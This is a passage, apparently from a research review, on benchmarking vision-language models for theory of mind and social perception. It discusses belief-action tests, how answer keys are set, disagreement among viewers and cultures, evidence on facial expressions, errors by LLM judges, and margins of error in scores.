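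If theory of mind requires a causal model, testers also have to compare a vision-language model's answers with each other. They could film the lunchbox story with actors, as a mime and with triangles, then check whether the model's predictions agree. Each version would need a simple question about what happened, because missing the lunchbox in the mime is a perception error and isn't evidence that the model fails to understand beliefs.

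To test consistency, researchers could give a model one clip that establishes what the woman believes and ask where she will go, then give it another that shows where she goes and ask what she believes. EgoToM already includes questions about beliefs and next actions. Where it has both for the same clip, researchers could check whether the action a model chooses follows from the belief it chooses. This check can be informative even when both answers are wrong.

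### From inference to action

In all of these tests the model only watches, but in *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) it takes part. The paper's benchmark, MOSAIC, puts two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent knows which box has the reward and must either help its partner find it or mislead the partner. The agents move, turn and make facial expressions over ten rounds, and they speak in three of them. At the end, the box nearer to the partner opens.

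Yan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models with at most 15 billion parameters, each in 200 games. They told the informed agent to act on its own preferences in half the games, and to consider its partner's beliefs and try to influence them in the other half. This difference should matter most when the two agents compete. An agent that ignores its partner's beliefs will walk to the reward and reveal its location, while one that considers them should lead the partner to the empty box. Telling the agent to consider its partner's beliefs did not reliably change its behavior in this way.

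Most models gave unclear signals, for example by looking at one box while moving towards the other. InternVL3.5 14B consistently moved and looked towards the reward in the cooperative games, but its partner's final choice was almost unrelated to these signals. Some apparent successes came from a fixed preference for one box, which succeeds whenever the reward is in that box.

A system from an earlier project by Yan and colleagues, with a built-in module for representing the other agent's beliefs, succeeded in all conditions. They then trained two InternVL models to imitate that system's moves. The smaller model's success rate at misleading its partner rose from about 0.4 to 0.7. But the partner tended to choose against the agent's signals even when the two were supposed to cooperate, so the higher score probably doesn't reflect better strategy.

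The study's title suggests that the models had the right beliefs about their partners but failed to act on them. MOSAIC doesn't establish that, because none of its main measures tests what the informed agent thought its partner believed. The models may have failed to infer their partners' beliefs, to act on them or to follow complicated instructions. MOSAIC also has no human score, and its only scenario is the game. The Director Task is better evidence for a gap between inference and action, since Zhang and colleagues asked the models both what the director could see and which block to move.

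Video generators have a similar problem. *MindWorldBench* (2026) gives 11 of them a starting image and a description of the situation and a person's state of mind, but doesn't tell them what the person should do. The generated people tended to act on the real state of the world instead of on what they believed, which the paper calls "Omniscient Bias". In the kitchen scene, such a generator would show the woman going straight to the cupboard. This error resembles that of a model that names an object's true location when asked about a false belief, but the generator may simply have drawn the most likely ending for a picture with a lunchbox in it. Prompts that differ only in the person's belief can separate these explanations, and *MindWorldBench* builds its 744 prompts on that principle.

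## Who decides the correct answer, and how answers are scored

Every benchmark score depends on where the answer key came from. PHASE and GridToM use answers from the program that moved the shapes. MimeQA and NEST use answers from annotators who watched the footage, and the answers for the Frith-Happé animations come from the psychologists who designed the clips.

### Programmers, annotators and designers

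Viewers can't always work out a program's settings from the movement, which is why PHASE needed human judgments as well as programmed goals. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) programmed one dot to chase another and varied how far the pursuer could stray from the direct path. When the pursuit was loose, viewers tended to rate the dots as moving independently, even though one was still programmed to chase the other. People differed in how direct the pursuit had to be before they saw a chase. Most of them returned about ten weeks later, and their individual patterns of ratings were stable.

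In a control condition, the pursuer chased an invisible dot while a visible dot copied the invisible dot's path, rotated by 180 degrees. Viewers couldn't see the chase, and they rated the clips as slightly less like chasing when the hidden pursuit was more direct. If the answer key were taken from the program, these clips would count as chases, and viewers would score lower for giving more sensible answers.

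Human annotators avoid this problem because they can only write down what a person can see, but an answer key based on their descriptions may keep only one of two good answers. *A Dynamical Generative Model of Social Interactions* let viewers describe computer-generated animations freely and took the most common term as the correct one. Some viewers wrote "pushing" where others wrote "pulling", depending on which figure's perspective they took. A model that chose the less common word would be marked wrong, even if it had followed the event perfectly.

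Designers who label their own clips know what they meant to show, but viewers have to infer it. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, Yun and Lu (2025) used 27 clips that people had made by acting out words such as "hug" and "escape" with two triangles on a touchscreen. They asked 114 students to pick the right word for each clip from the full list of 27. For most clips, the students' answers were spread over several words. GPT-4o also departed from the official labels and relied heavily on "follow", "avoid" and "hug".

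Some of this scatter is trivial, since "hug", "huddle" and "kiss" all describe two triangles coming together. But the official labels were also poor predictors of which clips people found similar. In a second experiment, other students picked the odd one out of three clips at a time. The similarity in meaning between clips' official labels had a correlation of only 0.14 with how similar the students found the clips. For verbs from viewers' own descriptions, the correlation was 0.41.

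### Viewers who disagree with the labels

People agree more when the question is simpler. In *Seeing social*, Varrier and Finn (2022) analysed data from 1,049 adults who had watched ten animations in a brain scanner. The adults said whether each animation showed a social interaction or random movement, or that they were unsure. The project that collected the data had labelled five of the animations as social and five as random.

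On average, the viewers agreed with the labels. For a clip of one triangle coaxing another, 886 people gave the expected answer and six gave the opposite one. Agreement was weaker for a "random" clip with four circles, a triangle and a rectangle, which 670 people judged non-social and 107 judged social, not counting those who were unsure. Viewers were also unsure more often about clips labelled random (9.4% of answers) than about those labelled social (2.7%).

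The Transmitter presented the study as a challenge to the Frith-Happé test and quoted Finn asking "who is to say what is correct or incorrect with these animations?" That is a fair question about the clip with the rectangle, but neither of the two clips that Varrier and Finn single out as ambiguous shows the familiar pair of triangles. The study is therefore weak evidence against the labels for the clips that Zhang and colleagues gave to models. Viewers also reported only whether there was an interaction, and those who all saw one might still disagree about whether it was coaxing or mocking. The appropriateness scores depend on that distinction.

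### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

Benchmark builders usually deal with disagreement by removing the questions that cause it. MimeQA lost only 20 questions this way. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic what emotion a work of art evoked in them. It dropped 919 of 2,783 newly collected works, about a third, because at least one language group had no majority answer.

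Removing items that people disagree on makes the answer key easier to defend, but it also makes the test easier than the situations it is supposed to represent. The human baseline rises, and a model that is always certain loses no points for it, because "it could be either" is no longer the best answer for any clip.

The alternative is to keep the ambiguous clips and record how many people gave each answer. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* did this with PHASE clips. At least ten people judged each video, and the researchers recorded what share called it friendly, neutral or adversarial.

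The clip with the rectangle shows how this could work for a model. Of the 777 viewers who were sure, 13.8% called it social and 86.2% non-social. Suppose a tester puts the same question to a model many times and records how often it gives each answer. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of viewers who gave answer *k* and *q<sub>k</sub>* is the model's share, their overlap is

Σ min(*p<sub>k</sub>*, *q<sub>k</sub>*)

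An overlap of 100% means that the model's answers are spread exactly like those of the viewers. The table compares four imaginary models.

| How often the model answers "social" | Score against the official label | Overlap with viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 86.2% |
| 14% of the time | 86% | 99.8% |
| Half the time | 50% | 63.8% |
| Always | 0% | 13.8% |

If the official label counts as the correct answer, the model that answers most like the viewers loses 14 points for doing so. Comparing each answer with that of one randomly chosen viewer wouldn't solve this, because a model that never answers "social" would agree with that viewer 86% of the time, while the model that mirrors the viewers would agree only 76% of the time.

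This method needs many viewers. If 13.8% of people see a clip as social, there is a 23% chance that none of ten viewers will say so. The spread of answers also includes careless ones, and it doesn't show whether individual viewers are unsure or are sure but disagree with each other. The method makes little sense for questions with a definite answer, such as which room the yellow triangle saw the white one enter.

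### Whether faces reveal feelings

Questions about emotion have a further problem because viewers can all agree on what a person felt and still be wrong. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the times they are angry and usually be angry when they scowl, and both would have to hold across situations and cultures.

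Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough to meet these conditions. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. A model that labelled people angry only when they scowled would therefore miss anger about three times in four, and it would also mislabel people who scowled because they were confused or concentrating.

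The classic evidence for universal expressions comes from Papua New Guinea. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, researchers asked people there to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy. Patterson and colleagues object that the main studies had people match posed, still faces to a supplied list of emotion words or stories. Many benchmarks use the same format, which lets people answer by elimination. Later work with other methods found less agreement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania, and a summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* mentions Trobriand Islanders who saw the supposed fear face as a sign that someone was about to attack.

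Researchers who believe that emotions have recognisable expressions reply that these studies tested too narrow a theory. *Mapping the Passions* argues that six emotions capture only a fraction of what people feel and show. On this view, evidence that six standard faces are unreliable signs of emotion does not show that an embarrassed smile or a triumphant posture is unreliable too, and researchers should study face, body, voice and context together.

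The defenders have since collected a lot of data. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos and asked participants what they had felt. The average expression a video produced predicted the average feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The instructions probably raised these correlations, because they told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings.

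*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, by Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. The links between expressions and contexts, such as weddings or sports events, were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. This is evidence that people make similar faces on similar occasions, but the people in the videos did not report what they felt.

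The disagreement between the two sides matters less for a benchmark than it seems to. A test question is usually about one person at one moment. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues' predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate, so their results don't justify an answer key that infers a feeling from a single face.

Mime partly avoids the problem because a character in a sketch has no feelings beyond those the performer conveys, so agreement among viewers is a reasonable standard. But the face alone is still not enough to identify an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent facial expressions, and viewers' judgments changed when they also read the scenario.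 These results favour questions that come with a story, like MimeQA's, over labels for isolated clips.

The people in Motion2Mind's reality-show clips had feelings of their own, but its answer key, like BQA's, contains only observers' interpretations. A high score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is right about the people in the videos.

### Keys that change with the culture

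Observers' interpretations also depend on where they come from. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including anger, boredom and pain, had matching meanings in all six countries studied. Other expressions matched less closely. For example, people associated one expression with contemplation in some countries and with doubt in others.

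*ArtECulture* has a separate answer key for each language group. The three keys have the same answer for only 13.6% of the 6,792 works of art, and three different answers for 20.3%. Some of this disagreement is due to the small number of votes rather than culture. Each key is based on only about four or five votes per work, so a second panel of English speakers would also disagree with the first on some works.

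Chen and colleagues tested 16 models. The table shows how often some of them chose the correct answer from nine emotion categories, as a percentage. The last row gives the average share of votes that went to the majority answer, which is roughly what a single annotator would score. This estimate is slightly too high because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
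|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 51.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2 | 50.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 50.4 | 41.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on *ArtECulture* | 66.0 | 76.0 | 60.5 |
| Votes for the majority answer | 70.8 | 76.3 | 70.1 |

All 16 models did best on the English key, and 15 did worst on the Arabic one. The English answers are not simply easier to predict, because the trained version of Qwen3-VL did best on the Chinese key. The untrained models seem to assume that everyone reacts as English speakers do. (The test is about what viewers feel when they look at art, so it doesn't show how well the models recognise emotions in the people depicted.)

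*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) applies the same principle to everyday situations. It presents the same scenario in different languages, and the correct emotion depends on the culture associated with each language.

A benchmark can cover many cultures and still hide such differences. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* has 5,095 questions about still images of rituals, clothing and social occasions from around the world. GPT-4.1 helped to write the questions, and each has a single correct answer regardless of who is looking. The best model scored 93.88%, but according to the paper, scores may be inflated because models tend to choose positive descriptions and many of the wrong options are negative. Scores on false beliefs ranged from 19% to 83%.

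### Errors by the judge

An LLM judge can grade answers wrongly even when the answer key is perfect. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with a human grader's on 352 MimeQA answers. The two agreed on 92.0% of the answers and disagreed on about 28.

Suppose that the human grader was always right and that GPT-4o is equally likely to reject a correct answer and to accept a wrong one, with a probability of 8% in each case. If *t* is the model's true score, the observed score is

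0.92*t* + 0.08(1 − *t*) = 0.08 + 0.84*t*

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 38.3% would then correspond to a true score of about 36%, and Qwen2.5-VL's 20.1% to about 14%. The models would stay in the same order, but the gap between these two would widen from 18 points to 22.

But on this assumption, a model that got every answer wrong would still score 8%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.6% on the grounding questions, so the errors can't be symmetric everywhere. On those questions, at least, GPT-4o must accept wrong answers less than 8% of the time.

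If GPT-4o misjudges 8% of a model's answers, the model's true score is within eight points of the observed one, whichever direction the errors go. Gemini 2.5 Pro's true score would then be between 30.3% and 46.3%, still far below the human score of 86.0%. Differences of a few points between models are less reliable, especially since GPT-4o also graded its own answers and might have been more generous to them.

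Agreement of 92% is also less impressive when most answers are wrong. If 30% of the 352 answers were correct, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the human grader 70% of the time. It would be more useful to know how many answers the judge wrongly accepted and how many it wrongly rejected, but Li and colleagues report only the overall agreement.

According to the main text of *MimeQA*, an answer is correct if it is semantically equivalent to the one in the key. The judge's prompt is more lenient and also allows answers that are not equivalent "as long as they are in the same ballpark", since people can interpret an invisible object in more than one way. That is sensible for mime, but a more literal judge would probably have given every model a lower score.

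### How much chance can change a score

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions that its builders could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 38.3% on 806 questions. For its 54.7% on the 75 theory-of-mind questions, the margin is about 11 points, so the interval runs from roughly 43% to 66%. GPT-4o's 45.3% and o3's 62.7% both fall within that interval.

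These margins are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the questions as independent. MimeQA has about eight questions per video, and a model that misunderstands a performance will probably get several of them wrong. If answers about the same video had a correlation of 0.1, the margin on the overall score would grow from 3.4 to about 4.4 points. However, all the models answered the same questions, so comparing two models question by question would be more precise than comparing their total scores.

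Small test sets make the problem much worse. Qwen2.5-VL's gain in theory of mind after fine-tuning, from 44.4% to 55.6%, is consistent with a rise from 8 to 10 correct answers out of 18, and each score has a margin of error of about 23 points. Even if only those two answers changed, both changes would be improvements one time in four by chance.

More questions would reduce sampling error but not judge error, because a judge that is too lenient will be just as lenient on the added questions.

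### Who set the human scores

The human baseline is also a measurement, often based on very few people. Some of them worked under quite different conditions from the models.

| | People | What they watched | What the models received |
|---|---|---|---|
| MimeQA | Number not reported | Not reported | Up to 64 frames for GPT-4o and o3, video with sound for Gemini |
| NEST | Five experts | Silent clips | Frames from silent clips |
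| GridToM | 12 people | Videos | Seven frames per video |
| EgoToM | Four people | The last 30 seconds | Between five seconds and the full clip |
| Frith-Happé animations | Ten typically developing adults | Moving clips | 16 stills in one image |
| Yun and Lu's triangles | 114 students | Moving clips, with replays | One frame in every five or fifteen |

Most of these differences favour people, especially their access to continuous video. EgoToM is a partial exception because some models received more of the clip than people did. Human scores also depend on who takes part. NEST's experts already knew the tasks, so untrained viewers might score lower. If MimeQA's annotators also provided its human baseline, the 86.0% comes from people who knew the kinds of question in advance.

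The human baseline of 86.0% seems low, given that the verifiers agreed with the key 97.6% of the time and the questions had all passed their check. The verifiers may have marked their own answers generously. Grading errors could also explain much of the difference. If GPT-4o graded the baseline with the symmetric error rate of 8%, people who were truly right 97.6% of the time would have scored about 90%.

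A model can also beat the human baseline by learning the answer key's labels, as VideoLLaMA2 may have done on BQA. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, ordinary adults match the official labels of a standard set of emotion photographs only about 80% of the time. A model that scored 95% on them would match the labels more often than most people do, but wouldn't necessarily be better at inferring what someone feels.

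A fairer comparison would give newcomers the same frames and instructions as the model, and have the same judge grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from people. A second group could watch the full video, and the difference between the two groups' scores would show how much of the gap between people and models comes from the missing frames.
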